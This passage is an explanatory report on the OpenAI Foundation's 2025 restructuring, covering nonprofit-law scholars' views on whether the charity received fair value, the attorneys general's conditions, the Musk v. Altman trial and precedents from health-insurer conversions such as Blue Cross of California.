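# Nonprofit Law Scholars on the Value and Purpose of the OpenAI Foundation's Assets

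## What happened to OpenAI's charitable assets, and which rules apply?

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory called OpenAI. It took its present name in October 2025, when a restructuring turned its commercial arm into OpenAI Group, a Delaware public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). In the restructuring, the Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. It gave up an older claim on the company's profits and some of its authority.

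Scholars of nonprofit law disagree with OpenAI, and sometimes with each other, about whether the Foundation received fair value for what it gave up. They also disagree about whether its money must serve the charity's founding purpose or may go to good causes in general. Many of the scholars' best-known statements date from before October 2025 and concern an earlier plan that OpenAI later dropped.

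### From laboratory to public benefit corporation

The founders incorporated OpenAI in Delaware as a nonprofit with no products or revenue. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in early cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk. Cloud companies also contributed computing credits.

By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors would not supply that much, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and sold stakes in it. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, the profit cap, which was 100 times the investment in the first round. The nonprofit had a right to everything the business earned beyond the capped returns,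 called its residual interest. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, so under its forecast most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit controlled its subsidiary, a limited partnership, by owning and controlling the general partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner manages the business, while the limited partners supply money and have little say. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) trace this control down another level, to a company in which Microsoft held a minority stake. That company's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their own returns, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on matters where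 the two might conflict.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and run itself. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it now needed so much capital that it had to offer investors the conventional equity they wanted. Scholars who discussed price in early 2025 were addressing this plan, under which the charity would have lost all control.

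OpenAI reversed itself on that point on May 5, 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder, but the profit caps would still be removed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI developer looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many. He called the change "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". Whatever the change is called, a charity that exchanges a right to uncapped profits for ordinary shares has given something up, and it is still fair to ask whether it receives enough in return.

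OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor announced the Foundation's new name and valued its shares at approximately $130 billion. In June 2026, the company filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

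### What the Foundation held before and after

Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, compared the successive arrangements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The arrangements differ broadly as follows.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan (dropped) | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Management of the business through the general partner | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of all company directors; approval rights over safety and security |
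| Financial interest | Residual interest above the profit caps; about 2% of the equity, by 2023 reporting | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion; no residual interest | 26% of the shares, then put at $130 billion; a warrant; no residual interest |
| Rank of the mission | Above investors' returns | Balanced against shareholders' interests | Above shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions only |

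The 26% was the Foundation's share at closing. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion.

The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which is separate from that stake and carries the right to appoint the company's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Both lead advocacy organisations in a coalition critical of the deal.

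The Foundation's power to remove directors is weaker than its power to appoint them, because shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If all ordinary shares vote equally, these shareholders, who hold 74%, could reach two-thirds without the Foundation only if the holders of about nine-tenths of their shares agreed. Not For Private Gain worried that they might remove directors for taking the mission too seriously, but still judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

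The warrant gives the Foundation a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that mark, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" without giving a number.

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing in December 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times report. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. The difference does not measure the Foundation's gain, since the $14 million evidently leaves out whatever control and the residual interest were worth.

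Despite its name, the Foundation is a public charity for tax purposes, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains. It is therefore exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year.

### The conditions the two states set

The restructuring needed two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, not to object. California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. In it, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, which is less than approving it, and reserved all of his rights as attorney general.

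Several of its terms protect the purpose. The Foundation must carry out the charitable purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation, a legal document filed with Delaware, and the company must have the same mission. While the Foundation holds its Class N shares, the company needs the Foundation's written consent to change that mission, sell the business, or issue new stock that carries a vote on directors. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission.

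On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of an AI model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

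How much these powers matter depends on who exercises them. At closing, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and in September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy coalition's review of the deal's first year, counted two Foundation-only directors out of eleven after his appointment.

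Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection after a review that began in October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions that largely match California's: control by the nonprofit, an identical mission for the company, priority for the mission in safety decisions, access to the company's technology, and advance notice of significant governance changes.

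Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, as its independent financial adviser to analyse the transaction. California promised not to object, relying on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Their claim does not account for Moelis or the independent advisers who, according to OpenAI, counselled the Foundation's board. But neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum puts a figure on the rights the Foundation surrendered, so outsiders cannot use these documents to check whether it received fair value.

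### The scholars and their 2024 article

Three scholars connected with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have commented on OpenAI's structure throughout. Rose Chan Loui practised nonprofit and tax law for decades and is the founding executive director of UCLA's Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. Jill Horwitz was the centre's founding faculty director and, by October 2025, held posts at Northwestern and UCLA. She was also the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's restatement of charitable nonprofit law, a summary of judge-made law that courts often consult but need not follow. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, is the centre's senior scholar in residence.

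Their joint article, "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", appeared in *Federal Tax Notes* in 2024, before any of the restructuring plans described above. It was prompted by the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and his return within days. In their own summary, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that press coverage had focused on the wrong protagonist. They described OpenAI as a set of entities built to advance a charity's legal purposes, and argued that if the directors dismissed Altman because they could no longer supervise him as chief executive, they were doing their duty. They thought the structure could protect the mission only if directors took their obligations to the charity seriously, and that investors and employees had strong reasons to want something else.

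They also considered what would happen if a later board dissolved the charity or rewrote its purposes. Either step would have to follow the bylaws and state law, which typically require notice to regulators. The existing assets would have to remain charitable in any case, but the authors wrote that the state and the restrictions attached to the assets would determine whether they had to serve OpenAI's *particular* purposes.

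Three law professors outside this group also joined the argument. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, works on tax and nonprofits and has run a large charity. Daniel Hemel is a tax scholar at New York University. John Coates teaches corporate law at Harvard and is a former general counsel of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Why the assets stay charitable

Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who own it, can divide its profits and can take what remains if it closes. Its donors no longer own what they gave, and its directors manage the property but have no right to take it for themselves. The directors owe their loyalty to the purpose in the charity's founding documents, and the property must be used for that purpose. Lawyers call such property charitable assets. OpenAI's charitable assets included the early donations and what the nonprofit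 built with them, such as its rights in the subsidiary.

A charity may still sell or exchange its assets, but it must get fair market value, the price that informed and independent parties would agree on, because any shortfall transfers charitable property to the other party. That price is easy to find for shares that trade every day, but there is no such market for control of a private company or for a claim on profits that may arrive decades later or never. Buyers often pay extra for the power to direct a company, which is called a control premium, and the value of that power at OpenAI is disputed. The parties were also not independent in the usual sense, since the nonprofit controlled the business on the other side of the exchange. Outside valuers therefore have to estimate the price that hard bargaining would normally set.

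Even if a charity gets full value for its assets, federal tax law and Delaware law both limit how its directors can use the proceeds. Federal tax law requires a Delaware charity to provide that, if it dissolves, its remaining assets will go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public purposes. An unrelated charity would satisfy that rule. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz in 2024, Delaware case law is stricter because it treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes.

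The doctrine of cy pres (from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible") lets a court redirect charitable money to a purpose close to the original when the original fails. If a fund for patients with one disease outlives the disease, for example, a court might redirect the money to the treatment of a related illness. The original purpose must usually have become impossible or impracticable to carry out, so it is not enough that directors find another cause more attractive.

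Enforcement falls mainly to attorneys general because hardly anyone else can sue. A cheated shareholder has a financial motive and a right to go to court, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and indefinite to sue, and donors generally have no say over a gift once they have made it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California law gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state charities that operate there, so OpenAI answers to both attorneys general.

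A private suit by Musk, a founding donor, over OpenAI's turn to profit reached trial. In May 2026, a jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Because the dismissal was about timing, it didn't settle what the Foundation was owed or how it must spend its money.

Bonta claimed that the concessions in the 2025 settlement "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had warned the year before that regulators' depleted budgets would make effective oversight difficult. According to Aguilar and Bracy, the attorney general's office confirmed in response to a records request that it was still investigating OpenAI in 2026.

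## Did the Foundation receive fair value?

Judging the exchange requires a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up, and none appears to be public. In a November 2024 interview on 80,000 Hours' podcast about global problems, Rose Chan Loui described what a valuer would have to price. OpenAI had not yet published its first restructuring plan but was already seeking to end the nonprofit's control, so she was discussing a complete separation. She said she was not an expert in valuation and called it a job for investment bankers.

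### What the nonprofit had to sell

Chan Loui named intellectual property, the residual interest and control as assets of the nonprofit. It seemed to own intellectual property, or at least rights to it. She had heard $37 billion as a low figure for the residual interest. The high figure was about $80 billion, half of the $157 billion at which investors then valued the whole company. Neither figure was an appraisal, and she added that other parties also had stakes in the $157 billion.

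In April 2025, while the December 2024 plan was still under consideration, she gave the most aggressive version of the nonprofit's claim on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* (2025). The nonprofit had supplied the first $140 million, the staff and the original intellectual property, so it could argue that everything the business later produced came from it. But investors had rights to be paid first, and she admitted she found it hard to say where the charitable assets ended.

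One of the programme's hosts, the economist Luigi Zingales, proposed that the charity should receive all the value that exists before new investment, plus at least a fraction of the value that new money adds. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because without new money OpenAI might soon fall behind its rivals and be worth little. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours, thought the nonprofit should be paid according to what the company would be worth once free of nonprofit control. This makes sense because the company needed the nonprofit's consent to reach that higher value, and independent parties would probably have split the gain.

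Chan Loui found the residual interest hardest to value. If Microsoft invested $10 billion with a cap of 100 times, it could collect $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything from that investment. She didn't know whether to call such a claim worthless or very valuable. But she thought it was revealing that investors asked OpenAI to remove the caps, since nobody would bother to remove a limit they never expected to reach. Their request shows that the claim was worth something, but not how much. OpenAI's explanation, that investors wanted ordinary shares, is consistent with either a small or a large chance of enormous profits.

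The nonprofit's board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology under the terms Chan Loui described. Fortune (2025) reported that the October 2025 deal gave the job of verifying AGI to an independent expert panel and let Microsoft keep its access through 2032, even to AGI models. A full valuation would have to include the loss of the board's power to make that decision.

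Wiblin mentioned a usual premium of 20% or 40% for control, and Chan Loui had also heard 40%. She understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed in principle that a premium was due. If the range of $37 billion to $80 billion did not already include one, adding 40% would raise it to between $52 billion and $112 billion. Wiblin expected a higher premium if governments and rival technology companies could bid. Chan Loui saw a difficulty with such an auction because ownership might be too spread out after the separation for anyone to hold control.

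She also thought money could not fully replace what the charity would lose. The charity mattered because it was inside a company building AGI, where it could guide the work directly. "It's not a numerical amount," she said. "It's a position that is rare." A premium measures what a buyer would pay for control, but a charity might need control for its mission even if no buyer valued it highly. So directors could get full market value and still have to explain why selling served the charity's purpose better than keeping control. Chan Loui thought they might do this by arguing that investors would no longer fund a company under nonprofit control.

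### A worked example

The residual interest and an ordinary share pay out in very different circumstances. The following illustrative figures are adapted from an example that Wiblin put to Chan Loui. They are based on the assumption that the nonprofit receives everything above $1 trillion, and they are not adjusted for the years it might have to wait.

| Assumed outcome for OpenAI | Value of the residual interest | Value of a 26% share |
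|---|---|---|
| $200 billion, for certain | Nothing | $52 billion |
| 1% chance of $100 trillion, otherwise nothing | About $0.99 trillion | $0.26 trillion |

In the second case, the nonprofit has a 1% chance of collecting $99 trillion, which gives its interest an expected value of $0.99 trillion. That is nearly all of the company's $1 trillion expected value. The more OpenAI's value depends on a small chance of extraordinary success, the worse it is for the nonprofit to swap its residual interest for shares. If moderate success is more likely, the swap gives the nonprofit money it would not otherwise have received.

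The threshold matters as much as the odds. If the company's future value were certain, the two claims would be worth the same when that value equaled the threshold divided by 0.74, the fraction that the 26% holder does not own. With a threshold of $1 trillion, the residual interest exceeds the 26% share once the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. Wiblin had also heard a threshold of $200 billion, which would lower that point to about $270 billion. If the company were certain to be worth $500 billion, the residual interest would be worth $300 billion with the lower threshold and nothing with the higher one, while a 26% share would be worth $130 billion.

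OpenAI never fully disclosed the real thresholds. Later investors could have lower caps than the first ones, and each new investment added to the amount investors could receive before the nonprofit. Without the full terms, outsiders can't tell which version of the example is closer to the truth.

### Musk's bid as a floor

In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake in the business. Press reports had put the nonprofit's compensation under the December 2024 plan at $30 billion to $40 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded the day after the offer, Chan Loui said that the offer set "kind of a floor" for the valuation. OpenAI had opened the nonprofit's interest to outside bids by announcing that the nonprofit would exchange it, and the board now had to consider unsolicited offers. The board could refuse this one but would have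 to explain why $97.4 billion was not fair market value, or why the sale would harm the nonprofit's purpose.

She listed several things the board could examine. Musk had not said whether the offer was in cash, and his investors' commitments needed checking. He might want to choose most of the nonprofit's directors, in which case their quality would matter. He also owned a competing AI company, which could raise antitrust problems. In the offer's favor, Musk said the nonprofit would return to its original purpose, while OpenAI planned to turn it into a general grantmaker.

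Chan Loui noted that most people saw the $97.4 billion offer as a tactic to make OpenAI pay more. A rival's tactical bid is weaker evidence of a minimum value than an offer from a buyer who simply wants the asset, and the sale never took place. Still, the bid made it hard to defend $40 billion without an explanation, and Chan Loui suspected that even $97.4 billion might be too low. She said it looked reasonable relative to a $156 billion valuation of OpenAI, but SoftBank was by then discussing an investment that valued the company at $260 billion.

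### Who bargained for the charity?

Hard bargaining between independent parties would be good evidence of a fair price. In November 2024 Chan Loui doubted that the nonprofit was in a position to bargain hard with the people who would keep any value it failed to obtain. Its accounts for 2022 showed about $19 million in assets. Its former employees now held interests in the business, and Altman wanted equity too. Investors had also put in $6.6 billion, which they could take back if OpenAI did not convert within two years.

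She saw some grounds for optimism because the nonprofit had its own lawyers, the newer directors did not seem to have a conflict, and two attorneys general were watching. She hoped the nonprofit would also hire its own valuers. But in February 2025, Altman publicly turned down Musk's offer before mentioning the board. She called this a slip because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's directors.

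The doubts continued after the final deal. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an essay critical of the restructuring, argued that four of the eight board members plausibly did not qualify as independent, although the company had determined that they did. It also noted that Fidji Simo had sat on the nonprofit's board while it pursued the restructuring, before becoming OpenAI's CEO of Applications. Such ties don't prove that the price was too low, but they are a reason to want evidence about the price from sources other than the board.

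Delaware probably has some evidence on whether the Foundation received fair value. Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the state's attorney general planned to hire a bank to help complete an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. The office later retained Moelis & Company. *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, lists fair treatment of the nonprofit as one of three questions in the state's review. Delaware's decision not to object is therefore real evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the attorney general had access to the company's financial records.

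But neither a valuation by Moelis nor a fairness opinion appears to be public. A fairness opinion is a banker's written view that a price is fair "from a financial point of view", a phrase that also appears in California's agreement with OpenAI. It normally means that the price falls within a reasonable range, so a price can be called fair even if a tougher negotiator could have got more.

### What the Foundation received

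The numbers in the debate come from different dates and cover different sets of rights, so it helps to compare each with the company's total value at the time.

| Date | Amount | What it represents | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $37 billion to $80 billion | Figures in circulation for a full separation | 24% to 51% of $157 billion |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | Musk's bid, including control | 62% of $157 billion, or 37% of $260 billion |
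| October 2025 | $130 billion | The Foundation's shares at closing | 26% of $500 billion |
| End of 2025 | $167 billion | $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in share rights | Not comparable, because it includes the share rights |
| May 2026 | About $200 billion | Value of the stake cited at trial | Not stated |

The $130 billion is three and a half times the low figure of 2024, mostly because OpenAI grew. The share of the company hardly changed, from about 24% to 26%. The final terms are still better than the early ones, because the Foundation also kept control and received a warrant.

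Gary Mendoza, a former California regulator, drew on the state's experience with the insurer Blue Cross to estimate that the charity should receive more than $250 billion. That is over half of the company's value at closing, and the $80 billion figure of 2024 was based on roughly the same proportion. A month before closing, the San Francisco Examiner's *Why advocates say OpenAI's $100B nonprofit plan is a bad deal* (2025) reported that advocates and leading philanthropic organisations also thought the offered stake, then worth more than $100 billion, was too small and wanted both attorneys general to reject it.

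If the nonprofit still held the roughly 2% of the equity that reporters had attributed to it in 2023, it gained about 24 percentage points, worth $120 billion at closing. It received these new shares and the warrant as payment for the residual interest and for the authority it lost. In the illustration above, $120 billion would be generous if OpenAI were headed for moderate success, but far too little if it had even a 1% chance of reaching $100 trillion.

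The warrant narrows that gap because it pays the Foundation in some of the cases where the residual interest would have paid most. Its tenfold condition requires average growth of almost 17% a year for 15 years, which would make the company worth more than $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. OpenAI says that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. That claim depends on the warrant, because Microsoft's stake of $135 billion was slightly larger than the Foundation's at closing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

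Microsoft also accepted a smaller percentage. It had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, and it received 27% of the shares. But its old claim was capped, and the shares entitle it to part of any profits beyond that cap, while the Foundation gave up part of its claim to those profits in exchange for its own shares.

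The harshest critics value the lost upside very highly. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI had transferred more of the public's "entitled value" to private interests than perhaps any charity ever. Zvi quotes the group in the blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* and thinks the "perhaps" is unnecessary. These judgements may be right if the residual interest was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but that value is disputed.

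The UCLA scholars have said less about the final price than about the earlier plan. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* examines the Foundation's tax status after the deal. Chan Loui and Horwitz do not appear to have published a view on whether 26% was enough. Chan Loui's remarks from 2024 and early 2025 were about the earlier plan, so they are not a judgment of the final price.

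### Cash the Foundation can spend

Chan Loui wanted the nonprofit to receive some cash as well as equity. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a charity that holds nothing else can't make grants. She compared holding only shares to waiting for a bequest from someone who is still alive. Wiblin thought the delay would be especially harmful for this charity because money for AI safety would do the most good before AGI arrived. He suggested giving the nonprofit the right to sell about 10% of its shares each year. Chan Loui doubted that OpenAI could pay the whole price in cash, since it kept having to raise money, and she considered regular cash distributions as an alternative.

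Under the announced terms, the Foundation received shares and a warrant, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy said much of the $130 billion existed on paper. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. In December 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million. So the Foundation is not short of cash in the way Chan Loui feared. Still, $1 billion is about 0.6% of $167 billion, and Wiblin's 10% would have been nearly $17 billion in a year.

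### Why retained control complicates the comparison

Under the plan Chan Loui discussed in 2024, the Foundation would have lost all control, and the price had to cover that loss. In October 2025 the Foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so it was not owed a full control premium. Its $130 billion stake therefore compares better with Musk's $97.4 billion bid, which would have bought control as well. Estimates that assume a complete sale are also less comparable for this reason.

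The final arrangement resembles one that Chan Loui had hoped for. In April 2025 she told Chicago Booth Review that the nonprofit might accept a minority stake if it had outsized voting rights over safety and could stop dangerous development. She said the nonprofit could ask for less money in return for that power because money was not its goal.

How good the deal was for the Foundation depends on whether its directors would use their power against the company's wishes. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said these directors "largely defer to Altman". A right that its holders never exercise does little for the mission, even if a buyer would pay billions for it. Not For Private Gain called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but still preferred it to the first plan. One of its main reasons was the Foundation's power over directors and model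 releases.

### The experts in Musk v. Altman

A jury heard some of these arguments in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. David Schizer, the former Columbia dean, testified for Musk about how nonprofits customarily behave. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, he criticised the 2023 deal in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and improved its financial stake, and the 2025 restructuring, which changed that stake again and expanded Microsoft's claim on future revenue if OpenAI achieved AGI. In his opinion, the nonprofit gave up significant value both times without adequately evaluating what it received in return.

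Schizer based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. In cross-examination, Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, argued that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer answered that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit's board must do.

Jackson then pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether it could not afford to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. His narrow point is sound, because a charity can have plenty of money and still have sold its assets too cheaply.

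A rising share price also doesn't show that the exchange was fair, because the rights the nonprofit surrendered would have risen in value too. Suppose again that the threshold was $1 trillion, and that OpenAI comes to be worth $2 trillion. A 26% share would be worth $520 billion, up from $130 billion, but the old residual interest would have been worth $1 trillion. If OpenAI instead collapsed, the shares would lose their value, but that wouldn't make the original price unfair. Fairness depends on what informed parties would have agreed to in October 2025, with the information they had then.

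OpenAI called John Coates, the Harvard corporate law professor, to answer Schizer. According to Local News Matters, Coates said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and that some of his opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them. This is a strong reply to the claim that the nonprofit gave up "significant" value, which needs at least a rough number, but a weaker one to the complaint about process. A critic doesn't need to calculate the value of what a board gave up to point out that the board never did. Neither expert offered his own valuation in these accounts.

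Daniel Hemel, a tax scholar, also testified for OpenAI. He looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it was not exceptional for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent, and gave the example of the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey candy company. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. His survey is evidence against the suggestion that OpenAI's structure is bizarre, and it supports the view that the Foundation's legal control is substantial, but it has no bearing on whether 26% was a fair price for the residual interest.

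The jury never reached that question, because it unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The finding also meant that the judge did not have to decide how much, if anything, the defendants should pay back. Musk had sought up to $134 billion by one account and $150 billion by another, and wanted the money to go to charity.

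Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the deadline issue was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if an appeal on the deadline succeeded, a court would still have to hear the dispute over value.

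## What do the health-insurer conversions show?

No court has decided what OpenAI's charity was owed, but state regulators have settled similar disputes about nonprofit health insurers. In an 80,000 Hours interview in November 2024, Rob Wiblin asked whether other nonprofits had made this kind of switch, and Rose Chan Loui called the health-care cases "probably our best example". She also relayed a caution from Jill Horwitz, an expert on the subject, that a couple of the resulting charities are very large but in retrospect should have received a lot more.

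Chan Loui did not name those charities or give figures, and at the time OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. A fair price can also look low "in retrospect" if the business later does well. The warning is strongest where the valuation was poor when it was made, and there is evidence of that in several of the cases below. Each case produced, or should have produced, a conversion foundation, a charity endowed with the value of a nonprofit that became a business.

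### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California began in 1937 as a nonprofit that offered Californians affordable medical coverage. It nearly failed in the 1980s, recovered, and then sought outside capital. In 1992 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and moved its most profitable operations there. According to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, Blue Cross kept 80% of the shares and 97.5% of the votes. It sold the remaining shares to the public in January 1993 for $517 million.

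California law required a nonprofit that converted to a for-profit to give the full value of its assets to charity. Blue Cross said it was not converting, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled the business. It called the plan a "restructuring", according to a 1996 article in The American Prospect by a director of Consumers Union, an advocacy group that fought the deal. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans of this type, approved the plan without requiring any payment to charity.

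Consumer groups and the California Medical Association objected, and legislators threatened a bill that would have charged Blue Cross retroactively. Estimates of a fair settlement ran from $500 million to "a reasonable percentage" of WellPoint's $2.6 billion stock market value. The legislators settled for about $100 million. Accounts differ on whether this was a lump sum or $5 million a year for 20 years, which would have been worth much less.

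Gary Mendoza, who has since estimated what OpenAI's charity should receive, became the department's commissioner in August 1993 and reopened the matter. By April 1994 he wanted Blue Cross to give at least $100 million to charity that year and 40% of its WellPoint shares to a new foundation. Blue Cross offered $125 million and a 12% stake in WellPoint, and Mendoza threatened enforcement.

Until mid-1994, Blue Cross would have lost its name in a full conversion, because the national association that licensed the name did not allow for-profit companies to be its main licensees. The association then dropped that rule, and in September Blue Cross proposed to give all its remaining assets to two new foundations. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* attributes much of Mendoza's success to the company's mistakes, which included insulting a leading legislator and irritating the governor.

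Blue Cross wanted to measure the value by WellPoint's share price, which was just over $27, while Mendoza's department wanted an auction. In March 1995 a rival nonprofit, Blue Shield of California, bid $4.5 billion for WellPoint and then $4.8 billion. The second bid was almost 80% above the company's market value, which was roughly $2.7 billion at $27 a share. That is about twice the 40% control premium Chan Loui had heard of, though some of the difference presumably reflected what a competitor could gain by combining the two businesses.

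WellPoint rejected both bids. Mendoza hired independent valuation consultants for the final settlement, which came to more than $3.2 billion (Consumer Reports, *Blue Cross and Blue Shield*, 2013). This was 32 times the $100 million of 1993. But 80% of Blue Shield's higher bid would have been $3.84 billion, so even the most celebrated of these settlements may have been too low.

### How the foundations were paid

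The foundations received both cash and shares. When the conversion closed in May 1996, WellPoint paid its shareholders $10 a share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996), so Blue Cross received $800 million on its 80 million shares. By the Los Angeles Business Journal's figures, the California Endowment started with about $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation, which held the shares, with $2.1 billion. The approved plan would eventually give the Endowment more than $2 billion, so much of the money from later share sales was presumably meant for it.

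The HealthCare Foundation initially owned 80.4% of WellPoint, according to Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997). By June 1997 its stake had fallen to 43%. In April 1998 it planned to sell another 7 million shares for about $470 million, which would reduce its stake to 33%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998).

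The foundation gave up its votes faster than its shares. Under Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997), it could keep up to 50% of WellPoint's votes for the first three years and 20% for the next two. After that it could keep only a small holding, which the company history puts at under 5%. It had to place any shares above the limit with a trustee. The trustee backed the company's nominees in director elections and voted on most other matters in proportion to the other shareholders' votes. The foundation still received the dividends on those shares and could order their sale. The separation protected the company as well as the foundation, since the national Blue Cross association had insisted on these terms to keep WellPoint independent of its largest shareholder.

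Because the charities received part of their payment in shares, they also gained from WellPoint's later growth. Its share price had tripled by about 2000, according to Governing, and the two endowments together exceeded $4 billion even after more than $600 million in grants. The payment evidently did not seriously harm WellPoint, which had become the country's fourth-largest health insurer.

### Prices that regulators accepted, raised or refused

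Other conversions show how far a first valuation can be from a later one.

| Nonprofit | First figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare, 1984 | $360,000 valuation | $45 million market value within a year |
| Family Health Plan (FHP) | $38 million valuation | $135 million market value two years later |
| Health Net, 1992 | $104 million valuation | $300 million and 80% of the equity paid to charity |
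| Blue Cross of California, 1996 | $100 million settlement | $3.2 billion paid to charity |
| CareFirst, 2003 | $1.37 billion sale price | $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion by independent valuations; sale refused |

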